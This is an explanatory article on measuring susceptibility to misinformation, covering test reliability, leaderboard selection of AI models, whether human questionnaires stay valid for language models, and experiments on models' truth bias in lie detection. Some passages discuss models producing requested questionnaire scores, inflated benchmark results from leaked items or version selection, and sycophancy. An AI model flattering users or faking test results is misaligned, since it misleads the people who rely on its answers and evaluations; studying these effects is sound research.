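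Suppose one session of a truth-effect experiment has a reliability of .30. Scores from two sessions will correlate at about .30, even if the trait is perfectly stable. Five sessions together have a reliability of 5 × .30 / (1 + 4 × .30) = .68, enough to show clear differences between people. Calio and colleagues could therefore have found almost no stability while De keersmaecker and colleagues found a stable trait, even if the trait was equally stable in both studies.

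Adding participants doesn't correct for low reliability. Suppose the true correlation between the truth effect and some personality trait is .40. If the test of the truth effect has a reliability of .30, the observed correlation will be about .22, even if researchers measure the trait perfectly. With 10,000 participants, the 95% confidence interval will run from about .20 to .24, which excludes the true correlation.

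### When more trials are not enough

Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026), in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, examined how well 32 earlier studies could measure individual differences. They used a signal-to-noise ratio, γ, which is the standard deviation of people's real truth effects divided by the standard deviation of the random variation from one judgement to the next. With L repeated and L new statements, the reliability is

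γ² / (γ² + 2/L)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, rewritten to start from a test with one repeated and one new statement. The 2 appears because the score is a difference between two averages, each with its own error.

The signal-to-noise ratio ranged from 0.03 to 0.81, with a median of 0.41, and the median expected reliability was .62. Zajdler and Schnuerch suspect that 20 statements of each kind were too few for Calio and colleagues to find a stable trait. But with 20 statements and the median ratio, the reliability would be .63. If the trait were stable, the two sessions should then have correlated at about .63, well above the very low correlation the study found. So the small number of statements doesn't fully explain the result. Either the experiment's signal-to-noise ratio was also unusually low, as Calio and colleagues' reliability results suggest, or people's susceptibility changed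 within a week.

The ratio depends heavily on the design, so a low one is quite possible. The table uses Zajdler and Schnuerch's estimates from a study by Henderson and colleagues, which tested the same people at four delays after they first saw the statements. The last two columns follow from the formula.

| Delay | γ | Reliability with 20 statements of each kind | Statements of each kind needed for .90 |
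|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | .74 | 62 |
| 1 day | 0.30 | .47 | 200 |
| 1 week | 0.08 | .06 | 2,813 |
| 1 month | 0.04 | .02 | 11,250 |

The random variation was about the same at every delay, but the differences between people almost disappeared. After a month, no practical number of statements would be enough to rank people. In another study, the ratio was only 0.15 after ten minutes, the delay Calio and colleagues used. That would give a reliability of .18 with 20 statements of each kind.

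The choice of task also matters. In one experiment that changed only the first task, people who sorted the statements by topic on first seeing them had a ratio of 0.61, while people who judged their truth had a ratio of 0.04. Zajdler and Schnuerch stress that most of their comparisons, unlike this one, are between studies that differ in several ways at once, so they can't isolate the cause.

Researchers also disagree about whether repetition makes some people more sceptical. Schnuerch, Nadarevic and Rouder (2020), in *The truth revisited*, analysed 38,904 judgements from 1,105 people and concluded that a minority reliably trusted repeated statements less. De keersmaecker and colleagues found no evidence of such people. The newer study has about 200 judgements per person, compared with 35 in *The truth revisited*, and Zajdler and Schnuerch now cite evidence that repetition doesn't truly make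 anyone more sceptical. It seems likely that repetition affects most people to varying degrees, and that a single session is a poor way to find out who is most affected.

The Spearman-Brown formula, with k as the number of raters instead of items, also explains why Allen and colleagues gained so little by choosing the members of a large crowd. The crowd's correlation with the professionals rose from .58 with eight people to .66 with 22, which fits a single-rater reliability of about .18. If selection raised that reliability to .31, about half as many people would be needed for the same correlation. The correlation would rise from .58 to .64 for a crowd of eight, but only from .67 to .70 for a crowd of 26.

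### How good the top 10% really are

The same reasoning applies to selecting judges by their test scores. If scores are normally distributed, the top 10% of people average 1.76 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying this by the test's reliability estimates both their real standing and their average score on a second test of the same kind. Sensitivity had a reliability of .68 in Hubeny and colleagues' political study, which gives an estimate of 1.19 standard deviations above the mean.

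In that study, the average d' was 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.49. The top 10% would therefore have an average d' of about 1.38 on the first test and 1.10 on the second. With a neutral threshold, those values correspond to 75% and 71% correct, compared with 60% for the average person. The selected group would lose about a third of its apparent advantage in d', but what remains is useful. Selection looks less reliable for individuals, because only about 45% of the top 10% on the first test would be in the top 10% on the second.

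A longer gap between the tests may shrink the top scorers' advantage more, since people can change. Maertens and colleagues found a correlation of .58 after eight months, so the top 10% on the first test would be expected to average 1.02 standard deviations above the mean on the second. For forecasters, with a correlation of .65, the figure is 1.14.

A longer test is more reliable, but with diminishing returns. By the Spearman-Brown formula, doubling Hubeny and colleagues' 80 headlines would raise the reliability from .68 to .81, and reaching .90 would take about 340 headlines. Selecting in two stages may be more efficient, with a short test for everyone and a longer one with new headlines for those who do well. The second score also gives a fair estimate of how good the selected people are, as long as nobody uses it to select again.

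### Choosing the top model on a leaderboard

A leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models by their test scores. Someone who picks the top model, like an employer who picks the top scorer on a headline test, should expect a lower score on a different set of items. The top model is probably good, but it is also more likely than the others to have been lucky in which items the test included.

If ten models' real sensitivities (d') have a standard deviation of 0.2, and a test measures each with a standard error of 0.2, the test's reliability is .50. On average, the top scorer's measured d' will be 0.44 above the group's mean, but its real d' will be only 0.22 above it. Its measured lead over the runner-up will average 0.15, and its real lead 0.08. If two of the ten models are picked at random, there is a 75% chance that the higher scorer is really better. These figures assume that the models'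 errors are independent. In practice, all the models judge the same claims, so an unusually hard set lowers every score, which affects the ranking less than independent errors would.

Developers can add a further layer of selection. If a company tests many versions of a model and submits the one with the highest score, that score is inflated before the model enters the ranking. Testing 12,000 people can produce a few dozen wizards in the same way. As with people, the remedy is to test the chosen version again on new claims.

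Retesting is far easier with a model than with a person. A model doesn't get tired or bored, and it stays the same unless its developer changes it. It also can't remember its previous answers if each claim comes in a new conversation without access to earlier ones. Raising the reliability in this example from .50 to .95 would take 19 times as many claims, or 3,800 if the original test had 200. At the pace of Allen and colleagues' participants, who took about 36 seconds per article, a person would need 38 hours. A model could finish in an afternoon, so the limiting factor would be finding 3,800 suitable claims with trustworthy answers.

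A tester can therefore remove most of the measurement error for a fixed model. But developers soon replace models with new versions, sometimes under the same name, and the new version has different training and may have a different sensitivity and threshold. Unlike a forecaster's record, which is still evidence about the same person a year later, a model's record describes a system that its users may no longer have.

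The old record is useful to the extent that the ranking of one generation of models matches the ranking of their successors. This match would be the equivalent of the forecasters' year-to-year correlation, and no amount of retesting the old models can measure it.

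## Whether human psychological tests stay valid when a language model takes them

Testing a model on thousands of claims makes its score precise, but the score can still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists check what a test measures by studying how people answer it, and their results may not apply to a language model. Nobody appears to have validated a headline test on current models, so the best evidence comes from giving models other human tests, mostly questionnaires about personality and attitudes.

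### Scores that don't match behaviour

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models three established questionnaires, on sexism, racism and moral values. The models ranged from the very small Gemma 3 1B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers presented each item separately and had each model complete every questionnaire five times.

To check reliability, Jung and colleagues changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't affect the answers and counted how many answers stayed the same. When they reworded the items, most models were about as consistent as 150 Americans who answered both versions. Most models also kept at least 75% of their answers when a question mark replaced a colon at the end of the prompt. Reversing the order of the answer options changed far more answers. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire,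 about what random choice among five or six options would give.

The scores also correlated with one another as they do in people. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (.47), and models that put more weight on fairness scored lower on hostile sexism (−.37).

Jung and colleagues then compared the scores with behaviour in realistic tasks. The models wrote reference letters for 24 men and 24 women, recommended neighbourhoods to users who differed only in race, and gave advice on moral dilemmas. If the questionnaires were valid, models with higher sexism scores should have written more sexist letters, but the correlations between scores and behaviour were weak or negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with words about warmth and kindness, which research on hiring links to discrimination. Within model families,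 larger models tended to score lower on racism but show more racial bias in their recommendations.

Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions, such as whether women are too easily offended, trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter doesn't. That is plausible, but they tested only 17 models, so the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of .47 runs from about 0 to .78. An observed correlation of zero between scores and behaviour would rule out a strong positive relationship, but not a modest one. The study also used just one task for each trait. Even so, it gives a clear reason not to rely on correlations between tests, which looked fine here.

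### Missing factors

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) used factor analysis to check whether the structure of human answers reappears in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Personality questionnaires usually include opposite statements, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted". People who agree with one tend to disagree with the other, but the models often agreed with both. On a five-point scale, the bias towards agreement was 0.6 points for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for the other two models, compared with an average close to zero among roughly a million people.

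Sühr and colleagues also had each model answer a second questionnaire as 100 different characters. People's answers to this questionnaire form five groups that correspond to five personality traits, but no model's answers formed these groups.

*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared answers from 365 British adults with about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models. The human answers roughly followed the expected factor structure. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, so it reflected how statements were worded more than what they were about. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made factor analysis impossible.

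The average scores did not reveal this problem. GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, which could look alarming on its own. But its cruelty scores rose with its honesty and humility scores (a correlation of .40), whereas in people the two are negatively correlated (−.33).

Some of these failures may be due to weak models. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) found stronger signs of the human structure in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. All the models in these factor analyses are now old, and current ones might do better.

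### Why models need not vary as people do

A factor describes how respondents differ. People differ in their genes, upbringing, education and interests, and these differences make some answers correlate. For example, someone who follows politics closely may be good at judging political headlines and poor at judging medical ones. Models differ for other reasons, such as their size, the selection of their training text and how their developers taught them to handle sensitive questions. Models trained on much the same web pages may hardly differ in which topics they judge well, so two factors found in people could merge into one, or a new factor could appear.

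Models are also related to one another, because developers often build several from similar data with similar methods, and some train new models on the output of older ones. Suppose 17 models belong to five families of roughly equal size, and scores within a family correlate at .8 on each of two measures. The 17 models then provide only about as much information about the correlation between those measures as seven unrelated models would.

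Asking one model the same questions 400 times doesn't create a population. If each item goes to the model in a new conversation with the same settings, random sampling affects each answer independently. The items will then be uncorrelated apart from chance, so no factor can appear, whatever the model is like. If all the items are in one conversation, as in the study by Peereboom and colleagues, earlier answers can influence later ones and so create correlations. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis depends on treating a model as a population. Their results are good evidence against reading the scores as human traits, but weak evidence about whether models have stable traits.

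Having the model play different characters creates more variation, but the results depend on which characters are chosen and how the model represents such people. Jung and colleagues avoided factor analysis for these reasons and treated each model as one individual.

### Measurement invariance

Comparing scores between people and models requires measurement invariance between the two groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the standard definition:

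F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X is the set of answers, ξ is the respondent's true level of the trait, g is the group and F is the probability distribution of the answers. Once you know the trait level, knowing the group doesn't help you predict the respondent's answers. For a discernment test, a person and a model with the same discernment and threshold should be equally likely to judge any given headline true.

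Suppose a test has ten false claims that fact-checkers have covered widely and ten that they have barely covered.

| | Widely covered | Barely covered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 14 of 20 |
| Model | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 14 of 20 |

The totals are the same, but on 20 claims with little published coverage, we would expect the person to get 14 right and the model only 10, no better than guessing. Coverage makes claims easier for the model but not for the person, so the same total doesn't mean they have the same ability.

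The MIST-20 didn't meet even the weakest form of invariance when Roozenbeek and colleagues changed only the question they asked people. It would be surprising if it did better when language models replaced people as the respondents. To check, a tester could rank the headlines by difficulty for people and for a large, varied set of models, then compare the rankings. Very different rankings would rule out invariance, though similar ones wouldn't prove it.

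Comparisons between models need invariance too. Sühr and colleagues mention MMLU, a widely used knowledge test with 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions. A simple average over all the questions favours models that are good at law, though there is no obvious reason to think law is a better sign of general ability than chemistry.

### What models know about the questionnaires

Models may also have seen a test during training. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of this in 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using four popular questionnaires, on personality, values, moral foundations and "dark" traits such as narcissism. It measured how well the models remembered the items, knew how they were scored and could produce a requested score.

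| Measure | Task | Average model | GPT-5 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item memory | Recite an item from its number (similarity to the original) | .31 | .56 | .32 |
| Item memory | Fill in an item's missing keyword (share correct) | .39 | .79 | none |
| Scoring knowledge | Name the trait an item measures (accuracy, as F1) | .94 | 1.00 | .20 |
| Scoring knowledge | Give the official score for each answer (average error) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 |
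| Target score | Choose the answer that earns a set score (average error) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 |

The baseline for reciting items is the similarity between an item and a general definition of the trait it measures. The other baselines are for random answers to a questionnaire with five traits or five answer options.

Han and colleagues conclude that contamination is strong, especially for the best-known personality and values questionnaires. The table supports this better for GPT-5 than for the average model, which recites items no better than the baseline. High scores for naming traits are weak evidence of contamination, because anyone who understands the word "talkative" can guess that it relates to extraversion. The study didn't include a comparison with newly written items, which would help separate memory from understanding. It also didn't test whether contamination changes a model's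 answers when nobody asks for a particular score.

The results on target scores are worrying even if memory plays no part. A model that can recognise what a questionnaire measures and produce almost any score on request could also produce whatever profile its training rewarded.

### Does it help that headlines have right answers?

A headline test may suffer less from these problems. The personality test item "I am talkative" is a claim about the respondent, and it is unclear what would make it true of a language model. A headline is true or false regardless of who judges it, so the score at least shows how often the model was right about those headlines. A good score is also harder to fake than a pleasant personality, because it requires the right answers.

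*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* offers a test of this argument. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and, after dropping eight with technical problems, checked whether benchmarks that are supposed to measure the same thing rank models similarly. Benchmarks of capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning usually did. Benchmarks of safety properties such as bias often didn't, and some pairs correlated negatively. This supports the argument, since capability benchmarks mostly have right answers.

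Desai and colleagues found that capability benchmarks agreed with one another almost regardless of what they were supposed to measure. They predicted which questions models would answer correctly, using either one ability score per model or a separate score for each benchmark. Separate scores raised the AUC by only .011 on average for a knowledge benchmark paired with a reasoning benchmark, and by .016 for two reasoning benchmarks. Knowledge and reasoning were therefore no easier to tell apart than two tests of reasoning. A model's score on a headline test might likewise reflect only its general ability, not discernment in particular.

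Two benchmarks were more likely to rank models alike if they shared an answer format (a coefficient of .275) than if they tested the same concept (.138). A model's ranking on a true-or-false headline test might therefore be closer to its ranking on other multiple-choice tests than to its ranking on how well it handles false claims in conversation.

Even a test whose questions have right answers may not measure what its name suggests. In BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, the passage often doesn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. Ranking models by BBQ accuracy gave an order closer to that from reasoning benchmarks than to that from other bias benchmarks, probably because a model can fail through poor reasoning as well as prejudice.

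Desai and colleagues also found a pattern in safety benchmarks that closely parallels the difference between discernment and response bias. Some of these benchmarks measure whether models refuse dangerous requests, and others measure whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. Models that did well on one type tended to do badly on the other, which suggests that they differed more in how readily they refuse than in how well they tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. A headline test with only false items would have the same weakness as a benchmark with only dangerous requests.

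Leaks do more harm to a test with right answers, because anyone who has the key can get a perfect score. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) describes how developers could game human intelligence tests by solving the tasks themselves and programming in the solutions. Something similar can happen with language models without deliberate cheating. Bean and colleagues discuss GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When researchers wrote new problems of the same type, models did significantly worse on them, probably because the originals had leaked into training data.

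Such leaks could plausibly happen elsewhere, since 38.2% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed reuse material from earlier benchmarks or human exams. They recommend testing for contamination and keeping some items secret. Of the papers that defined what they were measuring, 47.8% used a contested definition, and only 32.4% of all the papers compared models with people. Scores are therefore easier to interpret when a test has right answers, but the tester still has to show that they reflect discernment.

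### Problems specific to headline tests

The answer key of the MIST-20 is public, as are the fact-checks behind most other headline tests. A model may have learned from these whether a headline is true without being able to recite the headline, so a recitation test like the one Han and colleagues used could miss that exposure.

A newer model might also recognize GPT-2's style in the false headlines, though with headlines this short, topic is probably a stronger clue. Seven of the true headlines and none of the false ones report opinion polls, so a rule that calls every poll story real and everything else fake would score 17 out of 20 without any knowledge of the world. The median American scores 14.

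One remedy is to write pairs of headlines that differ in a single fact. For example, a true headline that younger Americans worry more about climate change than older ones could be paired with a false one that swaps the two age groups. Both would have the same style and topic, so a respondent who relies on style would give both the same answer. But the human norms wouldn't apply to the new pairs, so people would have to take the revised test too.

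The truth of some headlines also depends on their date. A report that support for a policy has held steady over the past year can be true in 2019 and false in 2026. A model could reasonably call the headline about Hyatt's hotel bathrooms false now, because the 2021 deadline in it has passed. Adding the publication date to the prompt would fix this, but the model would then be answering a different question from the one people answered.

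A model that can search the web may find the original article, a fact-check or the answer key itself, so the test measures search rather than judgement. Most users of current chatbots can turn on web search, so it makes sense to measure how well a model checks claims with it. But that result isn't comparable with norms from people who took two minutes and relied on what they knew. To measure unaided judgement, a tester has to turn search off and confirm that the model didn't use it.

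### Claims written after the training cutoff

Testing a model on claims about events after its training cutoff ensures that it hasn't seen the verdicts on them, provided it has no web access. Rewording old claims is a weaker solution. Jung and colleagues note that their reworded items can't have been in the training data, but a model that has learned that a rumour is false can usually still recognise the rumour in different words.

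Using new claims in a test doesn't ensure that it measures the same trait in models as in people. One of the questionnaires that Peereboom and colleagues used came out in December 2021, after the training data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ended. Neither model could have memorised it, yet their answers had too little shared variation for a factor analysis.

The answer key can also be wrong. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) had four models write misleading stories about events after the training cutoffs of the models they planned to test. GPT-4o-mini screened for stories that seemed credible and shareable, and accepted 8,201 of 10,794. Two people checked 150 of the accepted stories and judged 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false.

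Three models rated these stories only 0.4 to 0.6 points below genuine information on a seven-point scale. Kanaan and colleagues point out that without the human check, this would have looked like very poor discernment, even though the stories contained little falsehood to detect.

They also tested older, small models on 490 false claims from fact-checkers and 466 credible news items, all published since September 2024. The gap here was much larger, between 2.1 and 2.4 points, and it barely changed after they removed quotations, attributions and the names of American politicians. The models evidently didn't need those cues, but they may have relied on other differences in style, since the false claims and the news came from different kinds of sources.

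Using recent claims also changes the task, because a model can judge them only by plausibility, while people may have seen the news that morning. Human participants should take the test at the same time as the model, and even then they may have an advantage. New claims also don't stay useful for long, because the next generation of models can learn from fact-checks published online. A test needs a regular supply of new claims, and enough shared claims between versions to show whether one is harder than another.

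### Models as stand-ins for people

Some researchers use models to simulate survey respondents, which is cheaper than recruiting people and avoids exposing them to falsehoods. This works only if the model's answers resemble those of the people it imitates, and a model with excellent discernment of its own could fail to imitate people who have less.

Ma, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced the Simulated Misinformation Susceptibility Test in *Simulated Misinformation Susceptibility (SMISTS)*. It uses its own claims, not the headlines from the similarly named test by Maertens and colleagues. GPT-3.5 wrote 160 life stories, ten for each of 16 characteristics such as being elderly or distrusting scientists. GPT-4 then answered as each person, rating how accurate the claims were and how willing that person would be to share them.

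Ma and colleagues report that their simulation's results closely agreed with earlier research and with their own survey of 200 people. One exception was that more educated people were more susceptible to misinformation in the survey, while in the simulation education had little effect or reduced susceptibility. Ma and colleagues suggest that this was because two thirds of their human sample had a degree.

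The evidence for close agreement is weaker than it appears. Earlier studies disagree about several of the characteristics, and Ma and colleagues argue that a mismatch in such cases doesn't necessarily count against the simulation. This makes it hard for the comparison to show that the simulation is inaccurate. Their table of statistical tests also gives identical values for genetically modified food and climate change in all 14 rows, which looks like a copying error.

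Another of their results suggests that information GPT-4 had learned affected its answers. The simulated people believed recent false claims more than older ones, and their ratings of the recent claims were close to the human participants' ratings. Ma and colleagues think GPT-4 relied more on the life stories when it lacked the facts. If so, simulated respondents will seem too sceptical about any falsehood the model already recognises.

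*Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (February 2026) is a more demanding test. It gave models the profiles of real participants in three surveys, two American and one South Korean, and compared the models' simulated answers with the participants' own. The table shows the correlation between believing false claims and being willing to share them, and how much of the variation in belief the profiles explain.

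| Survey | People | Belief and sharing, real | Belief and sharing, simulated | Belief explained, real | Belief explained, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 486 | .61 | .93 | 7% | 83% |
| Climate | 377 | .42 | .96 | 10% | 76% |
| Pandemic politics | 708 | .34 | .75 | 23% | 74% |

Real people with similar profiles often believe different things, and they don't always share what they believe. People simulated by a language model are far more predictable. Their beliefs also depend too heavily on attitudes such as trust in science and political leaning. Information about a person's social contacts helped predict the real answers but made almost no difference to the simulated ones.

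Part of the gap comes from the method. The analysis averaged many models' answers for each profile, which removes the random variation that remains in a single person's answers. The prompt also told the models to answer only from the profile, which made some excess predictability inevitable. Neither feature explains why the models ignored social contacts, which the profiles also included.

These distortions would matter to anyone who tried out a new headline test on simulated people. If a few attitudes determine most of the answers, the test items will correlate too strongly with one another and with questionnaires about those attitudes, and the test will look more reliable and more valid than it is. The three surveys also contained only false claims, so their results can't show whether simulated people distinguish true claims from false ones as well as real people do or are just equally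 skeptical.

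## Experiments on whether language models believe too readily

In lie-detection experiments, people judge whether someone is telling the truth, and they lean towards answering "truthful". Several teams have tested whether language models give that answer even more often than people do. These experiments measure the truth rate (the share of statements judged truthful) well, but judging whether someone is being honest is different from judging whether a headline is true.

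### Judging the author instead of the claim

Whether someone is lying depends on what they believe, not on whether their claim is true. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) collected short arguments on questions such as what camels store in their humps. A writer who believes the humps hold water and argues that they do is wrong but honest. If the same writer argues, to earn a bonus, that the humps hold fat, the text is correct but the writer is lying. Knowing about camels helps a respondent judge whether the claim is true, but it can mislead a respondent judging whether the writer is lying.

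Models seem to confuse judging whether a writer is sincere with judging whether a claim is true. Velutharambath and colleagues told their models that intention mattered more than factual accuracy. Yet when Mistral 7B, a small open model, called an honest author a liar, the reason it gave most often was that the text misrepresented facts or science. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* reports a similar confusion in a study of 24 models. When a user wrote "I believe that…", models released since May 2024 were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge the belief if it was false than if it was true.

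Scores on the two tasks also differ greatly. In the same study, the newer models correctly judged 91.1% of true factual statements and 91.5% of false ones, which corresponds to a d' of about 2.7 and a neutral threshold. Older models correctly judged 84.8% and 71.5%, which corresponds to a d' of 1.6 and a slight lean towards "true" (c = −0.23). *Misinformation Detection by AI Chatbots and Humans* reports that 15 chatbots told true from false claims much more accurately than 2,461 people did, although many of the chatbots leaned strongly towards accepting or rejecting claims. People also judge claims more accurately than they detect lies. Gawronski estimates that they judge about 75% of claims correctly, according to the Association for Psychological Science, while Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis puts their accuracy at detecting lies at 54%. A model that judges nearly every author to be honest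 may therefore still be good at rejecting false claims.

### Eight models and 200 hotel reviews

Markowitz and Hancock (2024) began the comparison between people and models with *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, which collected nearly 1,000 judgements from people and early chatbots. People were right 50–53% of the time and judged statements true 59–64% of the time, depending on the prompt. The chatbots judged them true 67–99% of the time.

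*Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) repeated part of this experiment with eight newer models. It used 100 truthful and 100 deceptive hotel reviews from a collection published in 2011. Each model judged every review under three prompts, for a total of 4,800 judgements. The neutral prompt asked whether the writer was lying or telling the truth. The second prompt warned that the text might be deceptive, and the third correctly told the model that half of the reviews were deceptive.

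Barkett and colleagues paired a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, with a non-reasoning model from each of three companies. The reasoning models averaged a truth rate of 59.33%, compared with 71.00% for the non-reasoning models. Barkett and colleagues suggest that the extra steps interrupt a default tendency to believe.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. DeepSeek's reasoning model had a higher truth rate than its non-reasoning model (78.67% against 55.33%). The averages also leave out two of the eight models, the reasoning model o4-mini (88.5%) and the non-reasoning GPT-3.5 Turbo (42.0%). Including them reverses the result, with reasoning models averaging 66.6% and the others 63.7%.

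The table shows the results for the neutral prompt, with "truthful" as the signal and d' and c calculated from the published percentages.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct | Truth rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (reasoning) | .75 | .41 | 67.0% | 57.5% | 0.90 | −0.22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | .86 | .47 | 69.5% | 66.5% | 1.16 | −0.50 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | .95 | .90 | 52.5% | 92.5% | 0.36 | −1.46 |
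| o4-mini (reasoning) | .96 | .93 | 51.5% | 94.0% | 0.27 | −1.61 |
| GPT-4.1 | .99 | .90 | 54.5% | 94.5% | 1.04 | −1.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | .92 | .67 | 62.5% | 79.5% | 0.97 | −0.92 |
| DeepSeek V3 | .64 | .56 | 54.0% | 60.0% | 0.21 | −0.25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .58 | .48 | 55.0% | 53.0% | 0.25 | −0.08 |
| People | .66 | .61 | 52.6% | 63.9% | 0.14 | −0.36 |

GPT-4.1 had about the same d' as o3 and a far higher one than DeepSeek V3, even though its accuracy was much lower than o3's and about as low as V3's. Its accuracy was low because it called almost every review truthful, but the few it called deceptive were nearly all deceptive. Averaged over the three prompts, o3 was right 69.5% of the time and GPT-4.1 57.2%, yet their average d' was almost the same (1.04 and 1.06).

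These estimates are rough when a model gives nearly the same answer every time. GPT-4.1's d' of 1.04 has a standard error of about 0.4, and one more mistake on a truthful review would have lowered it to 0.77. The comparison also depends on the equal-spread condition, which matters more when two thresholds are this far apart.

The human row comes from Markowitz and Hancock, whose participants judged hotel reviews and other kinds of statements. Barkett and colleagues conclude that even reasoning models have higher truth rates than people. With the neutral prompt, the three paired reasoning models did average higher than people (72.2% against 63.9%), though o3's rate was not higher. When told that half the statements were lies, these models averaged 56.7% and people 59.3%.

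Converting the older chatbots' results to d' changes the reading even more, because it shows that telling them the true share of lies mostly made them more likely to call any statement a lie. They detected 1.05% of lies with a neutral prompt and 44.67% when told the true share, but their hit rate, the proportion of truthful statements they accepted, fell from 99.75% to 78%. For the three chatbots combined, d' rose only from about 0.50 to 0.64, while c moved from −2.56 to −0.45.

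### Sycophancy or a low threshold

GPT-4.1 correctly judged 98% of the truthful reviews but only 16.33% of the deceptive ones, averaged over the three prompts. Barkett and colleagues found a similar imbalance in o4-mini and R1 and describe it as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy.

The experiment can't show sycophancy, because the user never expressed an opinion about the reviews and wasn't presented as their author. Any model with a low threshold for judging reviews truthful will do well on truthful reviews and badly on deceptive ones. The threshold might be low because the model learned that most reviews are honest or that accusing people of lying is rude, or because it favours one answer word. To test for sycophancy, a researcher could present the same reviews with the user sometimes trusting the writer and sometimes doubting them.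 If the model judged more reviews truthful when the user trusted the writer, sycophancy would be a reasonable explanation.

It is also doubtful that reasoning generally makes models less trusting. When Velutharambath and colleagues asked small models to reason step by step before judging, the models began to call most texts deceptive. On one set of 400 texts, the share that Llama 8B called truthful fell from 84% to 28%, but its accuracy stayed at 47–48%. Step-by-step reasoning can evidently shift a model's threshold for calling a text truthful a long way without improving its accuracy. In larger models, such as GPT-4o, the lean towards "truthful" largely returned.

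### Seven theories of lying

In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (August 2026), Markowitz and Levine tested whether models would detect lies better if they had a theory of how liars behave. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash each judged 700 statements: hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and two sets of interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game.

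Every prompt summarised one of seven theories. In half of the runs, software also searched that theory's main publications and added the six most relevant passages to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The models made 39,200 judgements in total.

The passages made almost no difference. Accuracy was 54.5% with them and 54.6% without, and the truth rate was 57.0% with them and 59.7% without. The choice of theory mattered much more, as the combined results show. (The values of d' and c are again calculated from the published percentages.)

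| Theory in the prompt | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct | Truth rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability approach | .394 | .217 | 55.2% | 32.2% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Details and complications | .548 | .354 | 58.8% | 46.9% | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Ekman's leakage approach | .576 | .531 | 53.2% | 55.7% | 0.11 | −0.13 |
| Four-factor theory | .597 | .562 | 53.2% | 58.3% | 0.09 | −0.20 |
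| Interpersonal deception theory | .583 | .599 | 50.9% | 58.9% | −0.04 | −0.23 |
| Information manipulation theory | .676 | .690 | 52.7% | 68.2% | −0.04 | −0.48 |
| Truth-default theory | .887 | .872 | 57.9% | 88.1% | 0.07 | −1.17 |

The hit rate and the false-alarm rate mostly rise together down the table, whereas a theory that helped a model notice lies would raise the hit rate and lower the false-alarm rate. From the verifiability approach to truth-default theory, the hit rate rises by 49 points and the false-alarm rate by 66. Markowitz and Levine draw the same conclusion from the effect sizes, since the theory accounted for 11% of the variation in how often models answered "truthful" but only 0.3% of the variation in accuracy. In their view, a theory gave the models a rule to decide by when the text offered little evidence.

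The content of the theories makes this plausible. The verifiability approach holds that honest people offer details that someone could check. Many honest texts, such as an opinion about a friend, contain few such details, so a model that follows the theory will distrust them. Truth-default theory, which Levine developed, holds that most communication is honest and that people believe by default. A model could take this as an instruction to answer "truthful". (Levine took no part in building the theory prompts' source collections or in analysing the results.)

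Accuracy is a particularly poor measure here because 416 of the 700 statements were truthful. Answering "truthful" every time would have scored 59.4%, higher than any theory did. This is largely why truth-default theory came second in accuracy even though its d' was close to zero. Markowitz and Levine report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of the four models and also had the highest truth rate. Since most of the statements were truthful, that high truth rate could explain some or all of its advantage.

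Combining five kinds of text also distorts d'. The models tended to judge the cheating interviews dishonest, though most were honest, which lowered the overall hit rate. The next table therefore compares two theories on each kind of text, without the retrieved passages. It omits the second set of interviews, which had only five lies.

| Text | Truth rate, details / truth-default | Correct, details / truth-default | d', details / truth-default |
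|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 50% / 98% | 70.6% / 51.6% | 1.08 / 1.00 |
| Opinions about friends | 41% / 91% | 51.7% / 50.6% | 0.09 / 0.08 |
| Court testimony | 55% / 81% | 55.6% / 58.7% | 0.28 / 0.68 |
| Cheating interviews | 52% / 84% | 51.1% / 73.7% | 0.01 / 0.05 |

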